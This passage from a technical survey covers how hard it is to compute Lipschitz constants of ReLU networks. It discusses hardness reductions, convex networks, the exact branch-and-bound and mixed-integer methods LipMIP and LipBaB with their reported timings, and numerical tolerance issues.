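The reduction also produces networks on which interval propagation gives a very loose bound. If every pair of vertices is joined by an edge, the largest independent set has one vertex, so the L-infinity constant is 1. Interval propagation ignores the conflicts between neurons. On a box just inside [−1, 1]ⁿ, it allows each of the n gradient entries to reach size (n − 1)/n, which gives a bound of n − 1. The overestimate therefore grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The theorem implies that every polynomial-time bound is also very loose on some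 networks, though these may be harder to find.

For the L1 constant, Jordan and Dimakis need a single gradient entry proportional to the number of active neurons. They add one more input, clip it like the others, and feed it into the neuron of vertex i with weight deg(i) + 1. They also change the threshold to 2(deg(i) + 1 − ε) and divide the neuron's output by 2(deg(i) + 1). Each active neuron then adds 1/2 to the gradient entry for the new input. On the three-vertex path, the steepest gradient is (1/4, −1/2, 1/4, 1).

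The last entry is 1, but the independent set has two vertices, so the printed entry is half the vertex count. The constant factor of 2 doesn't affect the theorem, and leaving out the 2 when dividing the neurons' outputs corrects the error.

### No approximation factor at all

Froese and colleagues later proved stronger results. They count the output layer, so their 2-layer networks have one hidden layer, and Jordan and Dimakis's construction is a 3-layer network under this convention. The results below give depth as the number of hidden layers.

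For ReLU networks with two hidden layers, approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is NP-hard under every lp norm. The argument starts from an earlier theorem that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output. Passing that output through one more ReLU gives a network with two hidden layers. If the original output is never positive, the new network is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the new network rises somewhere and its constant is positive. Any factor times 0 is 0, so even a crude approximation would distinguish the two cases.

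The same difficulty arises for networks that are never constant, which matters because nobody would use a network that is zero everywhere as a classifier. We can multiply the new network's output by a million and add the first input, x1. The Lipschitz constant is then exactly 1 if the original output is never positive, and around a million or more if it is positive somewhere, because the slopes in Froese and colleagues' constructions are not tiny. A fast algorithm therefore still couldn't guarantee an answer within a factor of a thousand.

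The argument doesn't extend to networks with one hidden layer, where a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether the network is zero everywhere. Computing the constant exactly is still NP-hard for these networks under every lp norm, including l1 and l-infinity.

### Networks with few inputs

The independent-set network needs as many inputs as the graph has vertices, so it does not show that the problem is hard when the number of inputs d is small. The small-d case matters because some real networks have only a handful of inputs, and data with many coordinates often lies near a surface of much lower dimension.

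In parameterised complexity, a problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) times a fixed power of the input size N. The function f may grow very fast, but the exponent of N must not depend on d. For example, 2^d · N² has this form, but N^d does not. With N = 1,000 and d = 10, the first is about a billion and the second is 10^30.

W[1]-hardness is evidence that a problem is not fixed-parameter tractable, just as NP-hardness is evidence that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. A W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as finding a clique, a set of k vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another, with k as the parameter. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable.

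Froese and colleagues prove that computing the Lipschitz constant is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even with one hidden layer. They reduce from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose vertices have k colours contains a clique with one vertex of each colour. The number of inputs must depend only on k, so the network has one input per colour, and the value of that input selects a vertex of that colour.

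Each vertex gets a whole number. For each colour, a group of neurons produces a narrow spike of height 1 at the number of every vertex with that colour. For each pair of colours, another group adds the two inputs and produces a spike wherever the result equals the sum of an edge's two vertex numbers. The sum has to identify the edge, so the vertex numbers come from a Sidon set, in which every pair of members has a different sum. For example, 1, 2, 4 and 8 form a Sidon set, but 1, 2, 3 and 4 do not, because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3. Each spike takes three neurons.

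The T = k + k(k − 1)/2 groups of neurons can all spike together only if the graph has the required clique. To express this condition in terms of slopes, Froese and colleagues add an input y and shift every other input by T·y. Each spiking group then contributes a slope of 8T in the direction of y. If the clique exists, all T groups rise together at some point, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 8T². If it doesn't, at every point at least one group is flat, and the constant is at most 8(T + 1)(T − 1) = 8T² − 8.

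For three colours, T is 6, so the constant is at least 288 if there is a clique and at most 280 otherwise. This gap is enough to prove that exact computation is hard, but it is too narrow to show that rough approximation is hard. The network has only k + 1 inputs, so an algorithm that is fast for small d would also find small cliques fast.

### Listing every region

For a network with few inputs, the obvious exact method is to list all the linear regions and find the steepest. Froese and colleagues describe how to do this layer by layer. The first hidden layer cuts the input space along one hyperplane per neuron. Within each piece, the next layer's pre-activations are affine, so that layer also cuts the piece along hyperplanes. A linear program checks that each new piece has nonzero volume, which also avoids the false gradients that LipMIP can include at kinks when the network is not in general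 position.

A set of n hyperplanes divides d-dimensional space into at most about n^d regions. With ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most n neurons, the method takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, times a polynomial in the network's size. One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons divides a plane into at most 500,501 regions, which is manageable even though there are 2^1000 conceivable activation patterns. With ten inputs instead of two, the maximum is more than 10^23.

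Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, this method is essentially optimal for a fixed number of layers, because any algorithm that works for all networks has a running time whose exponent grows at least in proportion to d. Froese and colleagues leave open whether some algorithm runs in time n^(cd) with c below 1. Such an algorithm could be much faster in practice, since with c = 1/2, for example, n^10 would become n^5.

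Depth, like input dimension, makes the problem hard. If the number of layers is unlimited, approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is NP-hard even for networks with a single input. In the proof, the network's early layers treat the input as a number written in base n and extract its digits one at a time, so one input can encode k separate choices using about k extra layers.

### Convex networks and zonotopes

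An input-convex network has nonnegative weights everywhere except in the first layer, which makes its function convex. Engineers use such networks in optimal control and other fields because the minimum of a convex function is easy to find. The Lipschitz constant can also be easier to find, depending on the norm.

With one hidden layer, we can scale the neurons so that every output weight is 1. If w1, …, wn are the neurons' weight vectors, the gradient in each linear region is the sum of the vectors of the active neurons. The biases don't affect the global Lipschitz constant of a convex network, so we can set them to zero. The gradients of the linear regions are then exactly the corners of a zonotope, the polytope formed by all weighted sums λ1w1 + … + λnwn with each λ between 0 and 1.

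Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, illustrate this with the function

f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1) + max(0, x2) + max(0, x1 + x2).

Its zonotope is a hexagon with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2), (1, 2) and (0, 1). The steepest gradient is (2, 2), so the L-infinity constant is 4 and the L1 constant is 2.

The earlier example, in which two impossible patterns doubled LipMIP's value for the L-infinity constant, was this network with a minus sign in front of the last neuron. In the convex version, those two patterns both give (1, 1), the centre of the hexagon. A norm is always largest at a corner, so impossible patterns never affect the result. The Lipschitz constant is then the largest norm of the sum of any subset of the weight vectors, and we can ignore the inputs.

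What remains is to maximise a norm over a zonotope. For a fixed vector s, the largest value of s · g over all g in the zonotope is easy to compute, because each neuron contributes s · wi if that is positive and nothing otherwise. The total is f(s), the output of the bias-free network at s. As with the linear objectives described earlier, the norms differ in how many vectors s we have to try:

- For the L1 constant, s runs over the 2d vectors with a single nonzero entry of 1 or −1. In the example, f(1, 0) = 2.
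- For the L-infinity constant, s runs over all 2^d vectors with entries 1 and −1. In the example, f(1, 1) = 4.

For convex networks of any depth, the L1 constant can therefore be computed in polynomial time, and the L-infinity constant is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs, d. Froese and colleagues prove both results using one linear program per vector. With ten inputs, computing the L-infinity constant requires only 1,024 sign vectors, but the problem remains NP-hard when the number of inputs is unlimited.

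For the l2 constant, no finite list of vectors is enough. Whether some other method could make it fixed-parameter tractable for convex networks was an open problem at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory. In 2026 several groups independently proved that it is W[1]-hard:

| Who | Norms covered | Inputs needed to encode a problem of size k |
|---|---|---|
| A pipeline of AI agents (July) | l2 | 2k + 1 |
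| Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (August) | l2 | 11k + 1 |
| Cao, Qi and Wang (August) | lp for every rational p strictly between 1 and infinity | 2k + 1 |
| Das and colleagues (August) | lp for every rational p strictly between 1 and infinity | 2k for l2 |

According to Das and colleagues, all four proofs encode choices as points on or near a circle. Their own reductions also came from language models, in May 2026, in response to fairly basic prompts. The researchers found gaps and flaws in these proofs and spent the following months correcting them and working out the underlying geometry.

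To get from the l2 norm to other lp norms, Das and colleagues use a Taylor expansion. For a small number u,

(1 + u)^p + (1 − u)^p ≈ 2 + p(p − 1)u².

Summing this over the entries of a small vector gives a constant plus p(p − 1) times the squared l2 norm. Near a suitable point, maximising an lp norm is therefore almost the same as maximising the l2 norm. When p = 1, the factor p(p − 1) is zero and the l2 term vanishes, which is consistent with the l1 norm being tractable in low dimension.

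With these results, the complexity for networks with one hidden layer is:

| Network | L1 constant | l2 constant | L-infinity constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any ReLU network | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard |
| Input-convex | polynomial time | W[1]-hard | tractable for small d |

Approximating the l2 constant of a convex network is easier than computing it exactly. An earlier sampling method gets within a fraction ε of the true value in about (1 + 2/ε)^d steps, times a polynomial factor, where d is the number of inputs. It succeeds with probability about 63%, which repetition can raise. For an error of 10% and five inputs, (1 + 2/ε)^d is about four million. Because d is the exponent, the number of steps grows quickly as ε shrinks. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) shows that no deterministic method can avoid this by running in time g(d) times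 a polynomial in the network's size and 1/ε, unless W[1]-hard problems are fixed-parameter tractable.

### Trained networks

These theorems concern algorithms that must work for every network. The hard networks in the proofs encode graphs or logic puzzles in their weights, and nobody has shown that training on images or other ordinary data produces similar networks.

The theorems rule out a guarantee, before looking at the network, that a bound's error will be small, but they don't limit how good a bound can be on a particular network. For example, the semialgebraic method's bound for the fully connected network with 80 inputs was at most 44% too high.

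It is hard to say which property would make a trained network's Lipschitz constant easy to compute. Sparse weights are not enough. Froese and colleagues prove hardness for networks with one hidden layer in which each neuron has only a constant number of nonzero weights, all of moderate size. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove it with whole-number weights and at most nine nonzero weights per neuron. Pruning a network therefore doesn't guarantee that the problem becomes easy. Froese and colleagues see no natural assumption that would keep the number of linear regions small, and they don't know whether networks trained on real data would satisfy such an assumption.

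The problem can remain hard even on a bounded region, since the independent-set network has all its steep regions inside [−1, 1]ⁿ. Restricting the inputs to a region helps if it leaves few neurons unstable. With N unstable neurons, we can try all 2^N on/off combinations and solve one linear program for each, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in N, however many inputs or stable neurons the network has. For 20 unstable neurons, this means solving about a million linear programs, even without branch and bound. An upper bound on N is easy to compute in advance by interval propagation, whereas the number of linear regions is not.

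## How large a network can be solved exactly

Researchers have computed exact Lipschitz constants for ReLU networks with up to about a hundred hidden neurons, but one network with only 48 was still unsolved after 12 hours. Running time depends less on the number of neurons than on how many of them are unstable and how loose the solver's bounds are.

### What decides the running time

Each unstable neuron can double the number of activation patterns. If the relaxation is tight, the solver can discard large groups of patterns after fixing only a few neurons as active or inactive, but it has to fix many more if the relaxation is loose.

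Enlarging the input region makes more neurons unstable and also loosens the relaxation. On the square [−R, R]², the pre-activations of the running example lie between −2R − 1 and 2R − 1. For any R above 0.5, the relaxation's maximum is

4 − 4/(2R + 1).

This is 2.18 for R = 0.6, 2.67 for R = 1 and 3.64 for R = 5, while the true L-infinity constant is 2 in all three cases. For neurons with several inputs, Huchette and colleagues note that the big-M relaxation can be arbitrarily bad even when the number of inputs is fixed.

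Depth loosens the bounds in both passes. For example, suppose a network has layers of 20 neurons without biases, and every neuron has ten incoming weights of 0.2 and ten of −0.2. If the pre-activations in one layer lie between −r and r, the outputs lie between 0 and r. Interval propagation then allows the next pre-activations to range from −2r to 2r, because the ten outputs with positive weights could all be r while the other ten are 0, or the reverse.

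In the backward pass, suppose the rates t for a layer of unstable neurons lie between −s and s. Each neuron can pass on any value in that range, so the rates one layer back can reach 20 · 0.2 · s = 4s. The backward intervals therefore quadruple with each layer, while the forward intervals double, because ReLU cuts off the negative half of a forward interval but leaves a backward interval centred on zero unchanged.

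Wide forward intervals cause some stable neurons to be treated as unstable, and wide backward intervals weaken the product constraints. The forward intervals are widest near the output and the backward intervals are widest near the input, so every layer of a deep network has at least one kind of loose bound.

### The networks LipMIP solved

Jordan and Dimakis timed LipMIP on several kinds of network:

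| Networks | Hidden neurons | Input region | Constant | Mean time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, 16 inputs | 32 | unit cube | L-infinity | 363 s | 305 s |
| Random weights, 16 inputs | 32 | unit cube | L1 | 18.8 s | 19.2 s |
| Synthetic data, 10 inputs | 70 or 80 | unit cube | L-infinity | 38.8 s | 34.9 s |
| Digits 1 and 7, 784 inputs | 60 | l-infinity ball, radius 0.1 | L-infinity | 69.2 s | 70.1 s |
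| Digits 1 and 7, 784 inputs | 60 | l1 ball, radius 0.1 | L1 | 4.6 s | 2.5 s |
| 100 classes, 8 inputs | 120 | l-infinity ball, radius 0.1 | cross-norm | 6.2 s | 14.3 s |

The smallest networks took the longest to solve, and the largest were among the fastest. LipMIP needed about a second for each of the 99 logit differences of a 100-class network when it handled them separately. The 100-class networks have few inputs, and the balls around each point are small. Jordan and Dimakis also trained them, like the digit networks, with an l1 penalty that pushes many weights towards zero. The penalty probably shortened the solve times by narrowing the intervals, but there are no timings for the same networks without it.

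The two rows for random networks use the same input region for both norms, unlike the digit tests. On these networks, computing the L1 constant took about a nineteenth as long as computing the L-infinity constant, probably because the relaxation is tighter for L1. It overestimates the L1 constant by 168% on average and the L-infinity constant by 462%.

Most of the standard deviations are close to or above the mean running time. Since running times cannot be negative, this suggests that many runs finish quickly and a few take several times the average. A user therefore can't tell from a network's size whether solving it will take seconds or an hour.

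### Splitting the input region

LipBaB, the other exact method for ReLU networks, has no binary variables and no big-M constraints. It cuts the input region into smaller and smaller parts until it can identify the steepest one. For each part it keeps a list of which neurons are on, off or undecided. The search then runs as follows:

1. Bound the gradient on each part by multiplying the weight matrices together, with 1 for a neuron that is on, 0 for one that is off and the interval [0, 1] for one that is undecided. The result is an interval for every entry of the Jacobian. Replacing each interval by its largest absolute value gives a matrix whose norm is an upper bound for that part.
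2. Take the part with the largest upper bound and find its first layer with an undecided neuron. All earlier layers are decided, so this neuron's pre-activation is an affine function of the input, and the points where it equals zero form a hyperplane. Cut the part in two along it.
3. Use linear programs to check which other neurons have become decided in each half, and compute new upper bounds.
4. When a part has no undecided neurons, its bound is the exact norm of its gradient, which is also a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Stop when the largest upper bound equals the best lower bound.

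For the running example on [−1,1]², both neurons start undecided. Each gradient entry lies in [0, 2], so the first L-infinity bound is 4. Splitting the square along x1 + x2 = 1 gives one part where neuron 1 is on and another where it is off. Solving a linear program shows that neuron 2 is always off in the first part, so the gradient there is (1, 1) and its l1 norm is exactly 2. In the second part neuron 2 is still undecided, so each gradient entry lies in [0, 1] and the bound is also 2. The search therefore ends after one split, without determining where neuron 2 is on.

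The first bound of 4 is worse than the 8/3 from LipMIP's relaxation, but the cut uses exact information about the input. Using the l2 norm throughout changes only the final step, and the bound then starts at 2√2 and falls to √2 after the same cut.

LipBaB also starts with tighter forward bounds than plain intervals give. It writes each pre-activation as an expression in the inputs and introduces a new variable only when it reaches an undecided neuron. Suppose two neurons output x + 3 and x + 2 for x between −1 and 1, and a later neuron subtracts the second output from the first. Intervals allow any difference between −1 and 3, but when the expressions are subtracted, x cancels and leaves 1, so the later neuron is always on.

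Every cut produces two nonempty parts, so a region with p linear pieces needs at most 2p − 1 parts in total, counting the ones that LipBaB later cuts. In the experiments in *LipBaB*, the largest network had 10 inputs, three hidden layers of 30 neurons and 3 outputs. With every input between 0 and 0.1, the exact constants took 56 seconds for the l1 norm, 79 for l2 and 60 for l-infinity. Under the l-infinity norm, the upper bound fell like this:

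| Time | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 272.4 |
| 18.9 s | 63.0 |
| 23.9 s | 55.3 |
| 60.0 s | 39.1 (exact) |

Most of the improvement came in the first third of the run. The next largest network, with 45 hidden neurons in three layers, took about three seconds under each norm.

The two exact approaches differ in what they can handle and in how they search:

| | LipMIP | LipBaB and ExLipBaB |
|---|---|---|
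| Norms | l1, l-infinity and others with a linear description | every lp norm |
| Activations | ReLU | ReLU; ExLipBaB also takes other continuous piecewise linear functions |
| Input region | bounded polytope | bounded polytope or the whole space |
| Bound for each subproblem | LP relaxation with cutting planes | interval matrix product |
| Neuron to split next | any unstable neuron | one in the first undecided layer |
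| Parallel computing | built into the solver | possible, because the parts are independent |

LipBaB must split neurons in the earliest undecided layer first, which is a disadvantage when a neuron near the output has the most influence on the gradient. In return, it needs no finite bounds on pre-activations, so it can compute the global constant directly by starting with every neuron undecided. Neither *LipBaB* nor *ExLipBaB* includes timings for LipMIP on the same networks, so it isn't known which search is faster.

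### Results from 2026

ExLipBaB, Splittgerber's extension, replaces the choice between on and off with a choice among any finite number of linear pieces. It supports MaxMin, for example, which sorts the two values in each pair of pre-activations. For each pair, the search branches on which value is larger. On the four networks from *LipBaB*, ExLipBaB reproduced the constants to more than ten decimal places under all three norms.

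Splittgerber then trained networks on three public datasets and computed global l2 constants on a desktop computer. The brackets in the table list the number of inputs, the width of each hidden layer and the number of outputs:

| Network | Activation | Layer product | LipSDP | Exact constant | Time for exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, [9, 16, 16, 1] | ReLU | 14.27 | 11.22 | 11.21 | 21 s |
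| Abalone, [9, 16, 16, 1] | MaxMin | 10.41 | 8.83 | 4.49 | 358 s |
| Wine, [11, 12, 12, 1] | ReLU | 5.86 | 1.30 | 1.74 | 37 s |
| Wine, [11, 12, 12, 1] | MaxMin | 3.78 | 2.87 | 2.79 | 2.4 s |
| Wine, [11, 24, 24, 1] | ReLU | 5.86 | 1.19 | unknown | unfinished after 12 hours |
| Wine, [11, 24, 24, 1] | MaxMin | 6.10 | 4.70 | 4.23 | 377 s |
| Bike sharing, [13, 20, 16, 8, 3] | ReLU | 30,848 | 5,895 | 10,802 | 39,283 s |
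| Bike sharing, [13, 20, 16, 8, 3] | MaxMin | 13,145 | 9,946 | unknown | unfinished after 24 hours |

The computation for the bike-sharing ReLU network, which has 44 hidden neurons, took almost 11 hours. For the wine ReLU network with 48 hidden neurons, Splittgerber's table lists 2.62 as the ExLipBaB value, but the search had not converged, so this is not the exact constant. The layer product of 5.86 in the same row is also doubtful, because it and another bound in the same column match the values for the smaller wine network and may have been copied by mistake.

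Splittgerber concludes that the complexity of the dataset affects the running time even more than the size of the network, and cites the abalone and small wine networks as evidence. The ReLU results fit this, since the wine network is smaller but took longer, but with MaxMin the abalone network took about 150 times as long as the wine network. MaxMin was also 17 times slower than ReLU on the abalone data, even though a MaxMin layer has one choice per pair of neurons instead of one per neuron, which should make it easier to search. Each row covers only one network, so chance differences between training runs could explain a lot of this.

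The size of the region had a clearer effect. For the wine network [11, 24, 24, 1] with MaxMin, restricting every input to a box around zero gave:

| Half-width of box | l2 constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 5.1 s |
| 0.2 | 3.61 | 40 s |
| 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s |
| 1 | 4.23 | 365 s |
| whole space | 4.23 | 377 s |

Increasing the half-width of an 11-dimensional box from 0.1 to 1 multiplies its volume by 10^11 but the solution time by about 70. The search does not examine most of the added space in detail because its bounds rule out a steeper gradient there.

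Splittgerber also tried starting the search with a good lower bound, found by computing the gradient at five million grid points. For the small wine ReLU network, computing this bound took 2.65 seconds and gave 1.677, close to the true value of 1.74. Starting with the bound greatly reduced the number of parts held in memory but not the number of steps, because LipBaB always works on the part with the largest upper bound and would never have reached the parts that the lower bound eliminates.

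Two LipSDP values in the table are below the exact constants, although LipSDP is supposed to give upper bounds. It gave 1.30 instead of 1.74 for the small wine network and 5,895 instead of 10,802 for the bike-sharing network, so certified radii based on these values would be 34% and 83% too large. Both values come from the network variant, which uses the invalid coupling inequalities. Splittgerber describes the 1.30 as convergence to an implausible value, but the error in the theorem is a more likely cause than a numerical failure. The valid variant, with one weight per neuron, gave 1.84 for the wine network, about 6% too high.

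### Testing whether a bound is exact

A search isn't always necessary, because an upper bound is exact if some input attains it. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) turn this into a test for networks with one hidden layer under the l2 norm in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*. Their "local Lipschitz constant" is the largest change in output when the input moves by at most ε from a chosen point, not divided by the size of the input change.

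The semidefinite program relies on the conditions p ≥ 0, p ≥ q and p(p − q) = 0, which together are equivalent to p = max(0, q), where q is a neuron's pre-activation and p is its output. The program combines quadratic inequalities derived from these conditions into an upper bound on the output change. The dual program gives the same bound along with a matrix H, whose entries stand for products of the inputs and neuron outputs. If H has rank one, it is a single vector multiplied by its own transpose, and part of that vector is an actual input within distance ε. The output change at this input equals the bound, so the bound is exact. If H has a higher rank, the bound is still valid, but the rank doesn't show whether it is exact.

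The valid inequalities for this problem include

(q1 − q2)(p1 − p2) ≥ (p1 − p2)²,

which looks just like the coupling inequality that makes LipSDP's network variant wrong. Here it compares the values of two neurons at the same input. It holds because ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or widens the gap between them. LipSDP's network variant applies the same inequality to changes between two inputs, where it can fail.

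Ebihara and colleagues tested the method on a digit classifier with 500 hidden neurons. They first removed the neurons that were off everywhere within ε = 0.1 of one image and replaced those that were always on with linear terms, which left 26 undecided. Solving the program then took 2,289 seconds and gave a bound of 0.1416 on the change in output. H had rank one to numerical precision, and the input recovered from it changed the output by the same amount. The top logit leads by enough that any change below about 0.149 leaves the prediction intact, so the result certifies this image at radius 0.1.

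Dividing 0.1416 by 0.1 gives 1.416, the average slope along the path to the worst input. This is a lower bound on the l2 Lipschitz constant over the ball. The constant could be higher if the network is steeper between two other points. The ball is also small, since an l2 change of 0.1 spread evenly over 784 pixels shifts each pixel by less than 0.004.

### Why verifiers handle much larger networks

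The mixed-integer verifier from 2017 handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, about a thousand times as many as the largest networks whose Lipschitz constants have been computed exactly. The 100,000 includes stable neurons, which need no binary variables. Verifying one input involves only a small region around it, where most neurons can be stable. In the running example, interval bounds are enough to show that neuron 1 is always on and neuron 2 always off within l-infinity distance 0.4 of (1, 1). *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) reports that with hundreds of unstable neurons, bounds from a full mixed-integer program are generally not accurate, even with a powerful solver such as Gurobi.

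Region size cannot fully explain the difference, because Jordan and Dimakis used the same radius of 0.1 for their digit networks as the verifier did for its MNIST test. Verification is also a yes-or-no problem, so the solver can stop early. If the correct logit leads by 5, for example, a rough bound showing that the lead stays above 0.1 is enough. To compute a Lipschitz constant exactly, the solver has to lower its upper bound until it matches the value of the best solution, and this step took most of the time in Jordan and Dimakis's tests.

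A Lipschitz certificate could use the same shortcut. Certifying radius r at an input with margin m only requires proving that the constant is at most m/r, so the solver can stop once its upper bound falls below m/r. This saves time when the true constant is well below m/r, but it doesn't give the constant's exact value.

The third difference is the backward pass. A verifier has no products of states and gradients, and it has no absolute values of gradient entries to maximise. It can also ignore kinks. *E-Globe* (2026), which describes a verifier, includes this small network as an example:

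y(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) − 2 max(0, 0.5 − x) + 0.1.

Both pre-activations are zero at x = 0.5. The output there is 0.1 whichever states a solver assigns to the neurons, so the coincidence does not affect verification. The network equals 2x − 0.9 everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 2, but LipMIP would return 4, the slope obtained by marking both neurons as on at x = 0.5.

### Techniques that could carry over

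Papers on exact Lipschitz constants mostly use networks their authors trained themselves, which makes progress hard to measure. Verification tools, by contrast, are compared regularly in a public competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's aim as an objective comparison of scalability and speed. Eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost, and the teams had to choose their settings before the organisers released the final test sets.

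LipMIP's forward pass is the same as a verifier's, so some advances in verification would transfer directly. For example, the stronger ReLU formulations and cutting planes in Huchette and colleagues' survey could replace LipMIP's big-M constraints. No published program for the Lipschitz constant appears to have tried this. When Luo and colleagues reviewed integer programming for the constant in July 2026, LipMIP was still the method they presented.

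The benefit might be limited, because these formulations tighten each neuron separately. In the running example, the relaxation reaches 8/3 at x = (0, 0) with both states at 2/3. For neuron 1, this point is a weighted average of the input (0.5, 0.5) with the neuron on (weight 2/3) and the input (−1, −1) with it off (weight 1/3), both of which can actually occur. The same holds for neuron 2 with the mirror-image inputs. Even the tightest formulation of each neuron therefore allows 8/3, and only a constraint that involves both neurons, such as a1 + a2 ≤ 1, can rule it out. Huchette and colleagues call this limit the single-neuron barrier and note that analysing several neurons together quickly becomes intractable.

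*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* concerns partial mixed-integer programs, which keep binary variables for a chosen set of neurons and relax the rest. Applied to LipMIP, this would give an upper bound between the LP relaxation and the exact constant. How tight the bound is depends on which neurons are chosen, and sometimes no choice helps. In the running example, keeping only one of the two binary variables gives a bound of 8/3, the same as relaxing both, whichever one is kept.

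Researchers have already used branch and bound on graphics processors for Lipschitz constants, but only to compute upper bounds. These processors can bound many subproblems at once, and *E-Globe* reports that this greatly improves its verifier's lower bounds. Shi and colleagues write the gradient computation as extra nodes in the network's computational graph, so software that propagates bounds through ordinary networks can process it. ExLipBaB's interval products would also suit a graphics processor, but its linear programs would be harder to run on one. Splittgerber expects branch and bound to handle only the smallest convolutional networks unless it exploits their structure.

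Another option is to train the network so that more of its neurons are stable. Jordan and Dimakis cite work from 2018 that did this to speed up verification. Such training should speed up LipMIP too, but none of the exact Lipschitz experiments described above tested it. Because it changes the network, it can't help someone who needs the constant of a network already in use.

### What "exact" means on a computer

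LipMIP and LipBaB are exact for an idealised network that has the stored weights but computes without rounding. In practice, solvers accept solutions that slightly violate the constraints, and a tiny violation can change the answer a lot.

Suppose both biases in the running example are −0.00000001 instead of −1. The neurons can never be on together, so the L-infinity constant is still 2, and the network is in general position. But at x1 + x2 = 0, both pre-activations are only 0.00000001 below zero. The linear programming solver used in *LipBaB* has a default tolerance ten times larger, so it can accept the pattern with both neurons on, which gives 4, twice the true constant.

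*LipBaB* notes that this problem can make the reported value too high, but calls it very rare. The method defines its parts with strict inequalities, which would exclude kinks, but linear programming solvers cannot enforce strict inequalities. If a program uses "at most" in place of "less than", a part can consist of a single point. For the identity function written as 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x), one such part is the point x = 0 with both neurons off, where the computed slope is 2 instead of 1. Requiring a small margin in every inequality would reject such parts but, as before, could also exclude a thin region that really is the steepest.

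Errors that lower the computed constant are the dangerous ones for a certificate. They can occur when rounding makes a computed interval slightly too narrow or when a solver wrongly discards a subproblem. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up keeps the intervals from being too narrow. The solver's final upper bound is also safer to use than the value of its best solution, even when the two agree to several digits.

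Checking the reported steepest region takes only a few matrix products and one linear program. Confirming that no other region is steeper requires rechecking every decision to discard a subproblem, as Hoen and Gleixner did for general mixed-integer programs. ExLipBaB and LipBaB agree to ten digits, which is good evidence that both programs implement the algorithm correctly, but weaker evidence against tolerance errors because the two methods search in almost the same way.

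Running the network on a computer also introduces rounding errors. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 2^−24 apart, and those between 1 and 2 are 2^−23 apart. In the running example, suppose x2 stays at 0.75 and x1 rises from 0.75 + 2^−24 to 0.75 + 2^−23. The computed sum x1 + x2 goes from 1.5 to 1.5 + 2^−23, so the output changes by twice as much as the input, even though the exact L1 constant is 1.

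A certificate can allow for this by reducing the margin. If rounding changes the output by at most e at any input, the certified radius becomes

(|f(x)| − 2e) / L,

where f(x) is now the computed output. One e covers the error at x and the other the error at the altered input. At (1, 1), with L = 2 and e = 0.0000001, the l-infinity radius falls from 0.5 to 0.4999999. The correction matters only for inputs whose margin is already close to zero.
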